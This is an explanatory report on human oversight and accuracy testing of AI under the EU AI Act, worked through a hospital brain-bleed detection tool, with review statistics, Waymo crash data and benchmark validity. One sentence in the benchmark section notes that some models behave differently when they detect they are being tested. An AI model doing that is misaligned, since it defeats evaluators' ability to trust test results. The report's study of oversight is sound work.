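According to ISO/IEC, a transfer of control should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time and complexity and interrupt both sides as little as possible. Designers have to plan for possible uncertainty on either side during the transfer. For example, a radiologist who takes over during an outage needs to know which scans the tool finished, which it never started and which it was processing when it failed.

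Under the specification, a controllable system must be able to show its state to the controller and must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system that can't receive instructions because it has lost its connection is out of control, even if it still produces correct results. Control counts as effective if the controller acts when the side effects are acceptable, uses the right control points and gets the intended result. A stop button could meet all these conditions in testing and still fail to protect anyone if the radiologist on duty never sees a reason to press it. ISO/IEC accordingly describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight.

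The ISO/IEC specification also uses a narrower idea of safety than the AI Act. In one of its examples, a system wrongly blocks a loan because it has overestimated the risk that the applicant won't repay. The specification classes this as a failure that does not necessarily put the system in an unsafe state. The applicant has still suffered a harm that the Act may cover, so a bank can't rely on the specification alone to decide when someone should intervene.

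### Fifty-five seconds a scan

Suppose the provider's instructions tell the hospital to have a radiologist reread the 8,150 scans that the tool clears each year. Over 250 working days, that averages about 33 scans a day, or about 98 minutes of work at 3 minutes each. If the rota allows 30 minutes, each scan gets about 55 seconds. This figure results from combining the instructions with the rota, which different people probably wrote, so nobody at the hospital may have decided that 55 seconds was enough.

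Time per scan also falls below the average on the busiest days. If the hospital scans patients every day but the reviewer works only on weekdays, about 67 scans are waiting on Monday morning, including some for patients who went home on Saturday, and the reviewer has 27 seconds for each.

An assessor can find the shortfall without opening any scans, because thirty minutes a day comes to 125 hours a year and the measure needs about 408. The viewing log shows how the staff cope. If every scan stays open for under a minute, the radiologist is skimming all of them. If the first ten get 3 minutes each and the rest are signed off seconds apart, the radiologist ran out of time after the tenth. If the log adds up to 98 minutes a day, the radiologist is taking the extra time from other work and will probably stop doing so when the department gets busy.

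Viewing times can mislead, because an experienced radiologist may read some scans safely in under a minute, and a scan can stay open during a phone call. It helps to compare them with the same person's times on scans that the tool did not process, and to count corrections. The hospital chose this measure assuming that rereading catches 60% of the missed bleeds, so the records should contain about 30 corrections a year. If they contain two or three, the review isn't working as planned, whatever the viewing times.

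### Everything, the doubtful cases or a sample

If the hospital can't find more than 30 minutes a day, the radiologist can read ten scans properly, or 2,500 a year. Reading the ten that the tool was least sure about would probably give the best results. The lower alarm threshold that the hospital considered earlier would have flagged the 930 scans just below the present threshold, which contained 30 of the 50 missed bleeds. Suppose the 2,500 least certain scans contain 35 of the missed bleeds, and the radiologist catches 60% of the bleeds in any group of scans when spending 3 minutes on each.

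| What the radiologist rereads | Time per day | Missed bleeds among these scans | Bleeds found per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cleared scans, 3 minutes each | 98 minutes | 50 | 30 |
| All cleared scans, 55 seconds each | 30 minutes | 50 | 10, if the catch rate falls to 20% |
| The ten least certain each day, 3 minutes each | 30 minutes | 35 | 21 |
| Ten at random each day, 3 minutes each | 30 minutes | 15 | 9 |

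Only reviewing every case gives each patient a chance of having an error corrected. It is the right choice where errors do irreversible harm and the organisation will pay for the time. If reviewers lack the time, it may do worse than reviewing fewer cases, although the 20% in the table is a guess that the hospital would have to test.

Reviewing the doubtful cases makes the best use of a short session, but it relies on the tool's own confidence estimates, so it will never reveal a kind of bleed that the tool misses with high confidence. If the tool also marked the suspicious area on each doubtful scan, the radiologist might catch more than 60%. The hospital would then, in effect, be lowering the alarm threshold, which takes even less effort.

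A random sample finds the fewest bleeds, but it can expose mistakes the AI made with high confidence. The hospital could therefore reserve two of the ten places for scans chosen at random. Those 500 scans a year would contain only about three missed bleeds, enough to warn of a large problem but too few to measure a small one. Organisations face a similar choice when they decide which steps of an AI agent's multi-step task need a person's approval.

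### Before or after the machine's answer

Showing the tool's answer first saves time and directs the radiologist's attention to the right place, but it also influences what they see. In a mammography experiment described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong suggestions sharply reduced the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared showing people the AI's advice with having a person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. When the judgements are kept separate like this, a shared answer stands, and a second person decides if they disagree. The study simulated this by recombining existing judgements from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. Keeping the judgements separate was more accurate in all ten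 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

The difference arises because people often reject correct advice that contradicts their first judgement. When the AI was right and a person had initially disagreed, that person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. A second person who had not seen the advice gave the same answer as the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, however, separate judgements did about 12 points worse than showing the advice, because people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. Separate judgements still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

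This is a serious drawback because oversight is meant to catch the machine's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. In the hospital, a radiologist could spot a bleed that the tool had missed, but a colleague could side with the tool and outvote them. Berger and colleagues also found, however, that separate judgements identified more of the true positives, such as real cancers, in every dataset. The hospital could keep the separate judgements and change the voting rule.

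The radiologist's opinion can't be fully independent of the bleed tool, because the tool moves suspected bleeds to the top of the worklist and the radiologist can guess its answer from the scan's position. The provider could keep this order, which gets urgent patients seen sooner, but hide the score and the marked area until the radiologist has entered a first opinion. Radiologists would then also keep practising the skill they need to oversee the tool.

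### One reviewer or two, and who may overrule whom

Having a second person review every case doubles the cost, but it may cost much less to use one only when the first reviewer and the tool disagree. In Berger and colleagues' study, 22% to 49% of cases needed a second reviewer, depending on the dataset. A radiologist who never made a mistake would disagree with the bleed tool on 950 scans a year, counting its 900 false alarms and 50 missed bleeds. That is about four a working day, and real radiologists would add some through their own errors. Because so few cases reach the second reviewer, Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to the most skilled people. In their simulations, pairing someone with a strong second reviewer raised accuracy much more than pairing them with a weak one lowered it.

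A majority vote treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but a missed bleed can kill a patient, while a false alarm wastes only minutes. A better rule for the hospital would let any one reader raise an alarm and require two people to dismiss it. A benefits office could likewise let one caseworker approve a claim but require two to refuse it. These rules would lead to more false alarms at the hospital and more payments to people who don't qualify for benefits.

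The rule also has to cover disagreements that nobody resolves in time. Gaube and colleagues list delays in escalating conflicts between the tool and the radiologist among the risks of oversight. If the senior radiologist doesn't answer the phone, the hospital could treat the patient as having a bleed until someone decides otherwise. The treating doctor should be able to keep a drowsy patient under observation even if the tool and both radiologists detect nothing on the scan.

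### Authority, training and incentives

A reviewer whose employer penalises delay or disagreement has the power to stop a system in name only. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish describe a term for this from international talks on autonomous weapons, "nominal human control", in which people lack the time, understanding or ability to influence the system in an informed way. They also list dimensions of control from NATO research, including having time to decide and being free to choose among all the possible courses of action. Each is a matter of degree, so a reviewer can have the authority to stop a system but too little time to use it.

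Incentives can take away that freedom without any written rule. Suppose the hospital expects 15 reports an hour. A radiologist who spends 12 minutes on the phone about a doubtful result falls three reports behind, while one who accepts the result stays on target. Gaube and colleagues warn that such targets reward quick acceptance. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for letting AI do the grading. The anecdote doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that an employer should check whether the workload is manageable before assuming that reviewers use their own judgement.

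The hospital could exclude time spent on disputed results from its targets, and promise not to punish anyone who stops the tool in good faith but turns out to be wrong. It should judge overrides by how often they were right, because rewarding every override could lead radiologists to dismiss some of the 950 correct flags. An assessor can ask to see the bonus scheme and speak to the last few people who stopped the system or delayed a result. If nobody has ever done either, the assessor can also ask the night staff what they think would happen to someone who did.

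Training has to cover the tool's typical mistakes and the procedure for stopping it, but also maintain radiologists' skill at reading scans. The hospital could schedule sessions in which radiologists read scans without help while the tool runs in the background. They would compare the results before any patient went home, so the tool could still catch anything they missed.

### What overseers want on screen

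Faas and colleagues asked the psychologists and computer scientists who had checked an AI's exam grading to design a better screen for that task. The twelve participants, in four groups, wanted to understand their role, understand the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people and with the AI. They worked on paper and had little experience of automated grading. Nobody has tested whether their designs would help people catch more errors, so the designs are best treated as ideas for a trial.

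Participants partly blamed the layout for drawing them into grading every answer. Two groups therefore left out the "accept" button for individual answers and kept only a button to finish the whole task. This conflicts with *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, which recommends documented confirmation before an AI's finding enters a patient's record. The right choice depends on the job. A radiologist who must approve each result needs a confirmation step, but that step would only slow down a safety officer who looks for patterns across hundreds of scans.

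All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, for example by the AI's confidence or by how close a student was to failing. They also wanted the screen to highlight the parts of an answer that determined the grade. Faas and colleagues suggest that average confidence for each type of question may explain the AI's strengths and weaknesses better than a score for each answer. For the bleed tool, the equivalent would be a line such as "less reliable after recent surgery", based on the tool's record with such patients.

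The choice of cases also affected how people felt about the work. One participant looked for answers that had received too many points and felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly and found the task more satisfying. Faas and colleagues also suggest showing overseers what their corrections changed. A radiologist who rereads 163 scans for each missed bleed might find it easier to stay attentive if the screen showed that last month's corrections had brought two patients back for treatment.

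Some participants wanted the AI to seem like a colleague. One group gave it a human-like name and face, and another drew a penguin that danced or smiled at good answers. Faas and colleagues warn that such features may increase bias. A hospital has particular reason to avoid them, because its radiologists need to doubt the AI at the right moment and may find that harder with a friendly assistant.

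## Testing whether the system performs as expected

The provider's figures for the bleed tool are a sound basis for predicting how it will perform only if the provider has stated the tool's purpose, chosen the measures and pass marks before the test, used enough cases that resemble real use, and reported how uncertain the result is.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without defining it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) finds no adopted standard, guideline or case law that defines it either. The paper divides the assessment into four choices: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and where to set the pass mark. Each is partly a value judgement, because it affects which errors count and whose errors the test reveals.

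### From a purpose to a measurable claim

To test a tool, a provider needs a more specific claim than that it "supports radiologists". For example, the provider could claim that, in adults scanned in an emergency department, the tool flags at least 90% of scans with bleeding inside the skull and raises false alarms on at most 12% of the others. If the tool is also meant to speed up treatment, the provider needs a separate claim about time to treatment.

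In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of answers that are correct. The AI Act uses the word more broadly to mean how well a system performs the task it was designed for. The narrower measure can be misleading when a system tests for a rare condition. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

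The bleed tool has the same problem. The table compares its current setting with the lower alarm threshold the hospital considered earlier, and with software that never flags anything.

| Measure | Present setting | Lower alarm threshold | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all scans it gets right | 90.5% | 81.8% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, or recall: share of bleeds it finds | 95% | 98% | 0% |
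| Specificity: share of bleed-free scans it clears | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Precision: share of flags that are right | 51% | 35% | No flags |

With a lower threshold, the software finds 30 more bleeds a year, but its accuracy falls below that of software that does nothing, because accuracy gives missed bleeds and false alarms equal weight. The provider could instead count each missed bleed as a certain number of false alarms. The lower threshold adds 900 false alarms and prevents 30 misses, so it is better if a missed bleed is more than 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

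Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that any such number is ethically controversial, because choosing one means weighing a patient's death against the health service's efficiency. But the hospital makes this comparison even if it never writes down a number. If it keeps the present setting although its doctors could handle the extra flags, it accepts 30 missed bleeds to avoid 900 false alarms.

Combined scores make the choice between missed bleeds and false alarms harder to see. The tool's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 67% at its present setting. A hospital could not tell from this score which error the tool makes more often, so the provider should report precision and recall separately. The Act's documentation rules require the provider to list its performance metrics and justify them.

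### Where to set the pass mark

A natural pass mark is how well people do the same job, but the provider has to decide whether to compare the tool with an average radiologist or the best one. The pass mark also depends on what the tool replaces. If doctors send patients home when the tool clears their scans, without a radiologist reading them, the tool should miss no more bleeds than a radiologist would. A lower pass mark may be enough if the tool only reorders the worklist and a radiologist soon reads every scan.

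Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned European standard on accuracy and robustness to describe procedures and leave the value judgements to providers, much as the draft risk management standard does. A provider could then choose a low pass mark and document it fully. Regulators could prevent this by setting a minimum pass mark for a single well-understood use, such as finding bleeds in emergency patients.

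### Test data that resemble real use

To keep the test scans independent of the training data, the provider should separate them by patient rather than by image. If two of a patient's three scans are in the training data and the third is in the test set, the tool may do unusually well on the third.

Reusing the same test scans also makes the results less reliable. Suppose the provider tries 20 versions of the tool on 300 scans that show bleeds, and each version would find 95% of bleeds in the long run. If the versions make their mistakes on different scans, the best will probably score about 97% by luck. The provider should choose a version using other data and run the final test once.

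Test results also depend on the mix of cases. Because bleeds are scarce, a provider might test the tool on 300 scans with a bleed and 300 without. If the tool finds 95% of the bleeds and raises false alarms on 10% of the other scans, about 90% of its flags will be right. In a hospital where only one scan in ten shows a bleed, about 51% of its flags will be right. A doctor who had read only the test report would trust each flag far too much.

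Finally, someone has to determine which scans really show a bleed. If the provider relies on reports by radiologists who saw the tool's answer, a bleed that both the radiologist and the tool missed will count as a correct "clear". Two radiologists who have not seen the tool's answer should read each test scan, and a third should settle any disagreements.

### What 285 out of 300 shows

Suppose the provider tests the tool on 3,000 scans and it finds 285 of the 300 bleeds, or 95%. Another 300 bleeds would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a share p found among n bleeds, it is

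√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

About 95% of such tests give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. This formula is slightly inaccurate when p is close to 100%. The Wilson method corrects for that and gives a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of tests.

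The test therefore supports a claim that the tool finds at least about 92% of bleeds, but not a claim of at least 95%. For a hospital with 1,000 bleeds a year, the interval corresponds to an average of 30 to 80 missed each year. The tool would have had to find 293 of the 300 bleeds in the test to support the 95% claim.

Whether a system passes can depend on the exact wording of the thresholds that Article 9(8) requires. If the threshold is finding 95% of the test bleeds, finding 285 is a pass. If the lower end of the interval must be at least 95%, the same result is a fail, but it is a pass if the lower end need only be 90%. The provider therefore has to fix both the figure and the wording before the test.

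More cases narrow the interval, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many bleeds, or 1,200. This hospital sees fewer than that in a year, so providers usually need data from several hospitals.

The interval covers only chance variation in the sample. If every test scan came from one model of scanner, the provider could report a narrow interval around a figure that is wrong for other scanners. Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty, has the same limit. It draws many new test sets from the existing data and records how much the score varies, so it cannot add kinds of patients missing from the data.

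### Small groups, rare conditions and faults

Results for small groups are much less certain. Suppose 30 of the 300 bleeds are in patients who recently had skull surgery, and the tool finds 27 of them. That is 90%, with a confidence interval of about 74% to 97%, so the provider cannot tell whether the tool does worse on these patients. The provider should collect more of their scans and report their results separately.

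Test sets contain even fewer cases for each combination of characteristics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that developers often balance a test set on each characteristic separately, such as gender and ethnicity. The set can have the right shares of women and Black patients but still represent Black women poorly. A provider that checks 20 groups should also expect about one to look unusual by chance. A poor result in one group is a reason to test that group further, and the provider should tell hospitals about the result in the meantime.

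Ordinary test scans rarely include the worst conditions, so testers have to create them. Buscemi and colleagues list tests such as extreme loads, deliberate faults, and red teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses as an attacker would. Testers of the bleed tool could send it 60 scans in ten minutes, as might happen after a motorway pile-up, remove some of the images from a scan, or cut the network connection halfway through. The tool should report that it could not assess a damaged scan. Clearing the scan would be a failure even if the patient turned out to be healthy. Because testers choose difficult cases on purpose, the failure rate in these tests does not predict how often the tool will fail in ordinary use.

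### A trial on site

The hospital should then run the tool in the background on its own scans, without showing doctors the results. A month of scans would include about 83 bleeds. If the tool found 79 of them, the interval would be about 88% to 98%, which is too wide to confirm the provider's figure. But the hospital would probably detect a serious local problem, such as a scanner on which the tool finds only 80% of bleeds.

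Somebody also has to read the scans that the tool clears. If the hospital checks only the flagged scans, it won't find any bleeds the tool missed and may conclude that there were none. The trial can show whether flags arrive before a radiologist would have opened the scan. The hospital needs a separate test, with doctors taking part, to see how they respond to the flags.

### When failures are rare

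A perfect score is uncertain too. Suppose 100 of the test bleeds are large and the tool finds them all. If p is the true chance of missing a large bleed and the cases are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If there are no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A tool that catches all of 100 large bleeds could therefore still miss up to about 3% of large bleeds. One miss in those 100 would raise the limit to about 4.7%.

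The rule requires a great deal of testing when even very rare failures matter. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the equation behind it to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, about 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

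The figure of 275 million miles is a best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

### What driverless taxis have shown since

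By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million, but their figure assumes that the system stays the same and that no deaths occur over that distance. Waymo combines results from several versions of its software and hardware. It does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison.

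Phil Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles, doubts that such mileage calculations are conclusive. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) points out that any software update or change in roads and traffic may make earlier experience irrelevant. The human rate is also hard to determine because it depends on many factors.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. In Waymo's data to March 2026, its cars were in 0.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo raised the human figure to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 73%.

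The reduction has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison over 7.1 million miles that found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes. For injuries, this stability weakens Koopman's point about updates, though it doesn't guarantee that the next update will preserve the reduction.

Results for a single city are less certain. Waymo (2026) estimates that human drivers in Atlanta would have been in about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance, while its cars were in none. Waymo's data page lists this as a 100% reduction, but cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of no such crash. Waymo claims statistical significance in Atlanta only for more common events, such as crashes in which an airbag deployed.

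Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have found a smaller but still large benefit. The IIHS announcement, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports that Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would usually report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The figure comes from the study *Rise of the machines*, in which the researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They decided that only 22% qualified or might have.

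According to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, the study found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers', partly because of the small sample. Waymo's figures show 79% fewer injury crashes in the city. The two comparisons count different events, so both can be right. A company that could choose between them after seeing the results would have an incentive to pick the more favourable one, which is another reason to define failure before testing.

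### The case for release

None of these crash data existed when Waymo first had to decide whether to send out cars without drivers. Waymo says it relies on a safety case for that decision. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Waymo's safety case describes the system, the methods and measures for checking it, and the test results. The company sets acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operations, and later uses crash data to check whether the argument was right.

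As part of its testing, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo has also compared its software with a model of an alert, unimpaired driver, a higher standard than the average driver.

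A safety case lets a developer combine evidence on rare events that it could never collect by driving. But the developer chooses the criteria and writes the argument, and a simulation is only as reliable as its model of how other people drive. Outside testers can provide a check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Testers can discover a rate that high within a few thousand miles, but showing that a system is safe enough takes far more evidence.

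### Medical devices and cars compared

EU law requires much of the evidence for the bleed tool before its release. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation of whether the device is safe and performs as intended in patients, and an outside body checks the evidence. The AI Act will also require thresholds set in advance and documentation of the tool's accuracy for the groups of people it is meant for. The provider still proposes the figures, but someone outside the company can reject them before any patient depends on the tool.

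American regulators have traditionally relied on manufacturers to certify their own cars, and much of the public evidence on driverless cars comes after their release. A federal order requires operators to report crashes, including minor ones, and the road safety agency can investigate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety says this monitoring needs improvement. States can add conditions. For example, when Kalra and Paddock wrote, California required a trained driver behind the wheel of any autonomous vehicle on its public roads.

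Part of the difference comes from what developers can test. A provider can run a new version of the bleed tool overnight on 3,000 old scans with known answers, without endangering anyone. A recording of traffic is less useful for testing a car, because it doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had braked earlier. The developer has to simulate their reactions or test the car among real people.

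RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that releasing cars before they match the average human driver might save more lives overall, because they could improve faster, although a public backlash after an early crash could stop the industry. The bleed tool's provider has a weaker case for early release, since it can find and correct many of the tool's mistakes on old scans. Early release also shifts risk to people who never agreed to it, such as pedestrians. A regulator that allows it should at least limit the first release and set a crash rate at which the cars must come off the road.

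### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

A chatbot that summarises letters, answers medical questions and writes software has no single purpose that developers could turn into a measurable claim. They usually report its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that nearly all had a weakness in at least one area.

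About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed meaning, so different harmlessness tests could rank different models first. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the rest often couldn't tell whether a model scored higher because it was better or by chance.

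A benchmark can also accidentally measure a skill it was not meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a structured format, so a model could get the answer right and still lose the point for a misplaced bracket. Other benchmarks may cover too little of the skill they are meant to test. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model will handle large numbers.

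Leaked questions are another problem. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which may include the test and its answers. When researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on them, probably because the original questions had been in their training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating its results as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

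In their review, pairs of reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately, and the review left out company tests that were not published at these conferences. Researchers are also trying to measure validity itself, as in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Until such methods are established, benchmarks are useful for ruling out weak models, but a hospital cannot use them to predict how well a model will do the hospital's own work.

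Suppose the hospital wants a chatbot to pick out urgant referral letters. A high score on medical exam questions would be weak evidence that it can do this, because exam questions contain all the necessary facts, while referral letters may leave some out or bury them in abbreviations. The hospital should define the purpose as this one use and test the model on its own letters. These should never have been published and, if possible, should have been written after the model's training ended. Even then, some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

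The hospital also has to test different versions of the instruction, since small changes in wording can change a model's answer. It could give the model 200 letters, each with the same five versions, and count a letter as a failure if any version produces a wrong answer. The 1,000 answers would come from only 200 independent cases, so the hospital must calculate the confidence interval from 200. If the model got every letter right under all five versions, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 1.5% for similar letters and instructions. If the developer then updated the model, the hospital would have to repeat the test.

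### A model statement of expected performance

The provider of the bleed tool could put the following statement in its instructions. The details are invented, like the rest of the example.

> Version 3.2 of the tool flags possible bleeding inside the skull on CT head scans of adults in emergency departments. The results apply only to this version, at the factory alarm threshold, on the scanner models listed in the annex. We tested it on 3,000 consecutive scans, one per patient, from four hospitals that had supplied no training data. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the tool's answer, and a third settled disagreements. We set the pass marks before the test: the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for bleeds found had to be at least 90%, and the upper end for false alarms no more than 12%. The tool found 285 of 300 bleeds (95%; 95% confidence interval 92% to 97%) and raised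 false alarms on 270 of the 2,700 other scans (10%; interval 9% to 11%). A hospital with 1,000 bleeds a year should expect the tool to miss 30 to 80 of them on average. Where one scan in ten shows a bleed, about half of the flags will be false alarms. We are less certain about patients with recent skull surgery, in whom the tool found 27 of 30 bleeds (90%; interval 74% to 97%), so a radiologist should read their scans without waiting for a flag. We did not test the tool on children or on other scanners, and it does not look for fractures, tumours or strokes without bleeding. The figures describe the tool alone, not the tool and a radiologist together.

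## Testing whether human control works

The provider's figures cover only the bleed tool, but patients depend on how well the tool and the radiologists perform together. Nobody can calculate their combined performance from their separate results, because a radiologist may catch the tool's mistakes, repeat them or add new ones. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, therefore treats human review like any other control, one that needs direct evidence of when it happens, how well it works and how it can fail.

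The AI Act does not expressly require anyone to test human overseers, although The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued that it should. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check human oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while the auditor records whether they detect wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. The checklist is much cheaper, but a hospital can pass it even if its radiologists detect none of the system's errors.

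### People and AI against the better of the two

In 2022, Ben Green complained that oversight policies take people's abilities for granted. Wilson and colleagues report that Green also saw no empirical evidence that such oversight improves decisions.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines the related question of whether people and AI perform better together than alone. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, it uses Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

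When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research group used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight will be weakest where an organisation bought the system because it outperforms the staff, as Bainbridge feared in 1983.

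*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeats the exercise for generative AI. AI agents did most of the work, from searching the literature to extracting the numbers, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is a correlation. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that the researchers missed.

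These averages do not prove Green right about oversight. An overseer who stops the few dangerous outputs but wrongly rejects many harmless ones prevents harm while lowering average performance. To find out whether overseers do this, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the machine is wrong.

### When the machine is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several such experiments in medicine. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The effect may be smaller in clinical practice, because no patient was at risk in the experiment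 and no product in clinical use is wrong on 30% of cases.

A study of missed findings is closer to the hospital's problem. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The absence of a prompt seems to have reassured them. If radiologists reacted in the same way to "no bleed detected", they would overlook about 30 of the 50 bleeds that the tool missed, compared with about 15 if they read the scans unaided. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

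Training in AI literacy gives people only limited protection against wrong AI advice. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six cases with advice from a language model. One group received advice with serious errors in three of the cases and reasoned less accurately than the other physicians. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. Medical experience may offer more protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents with more radiology training were far less prone to automation bias, although the study included only about 20 residents and used written case descriptions instead of images.

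The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. It also cites a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were with no advice.

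When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, it misled them about equally. Some of the tendency to follow wrong AI advice therefore has little to do with AI. If a hospital has a senior radiologist check the tool's result and then shows both opinions to a junior, it may just add a second source of pressure to agree.

### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

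In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report one of the largest experiments on oversight, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' payment depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

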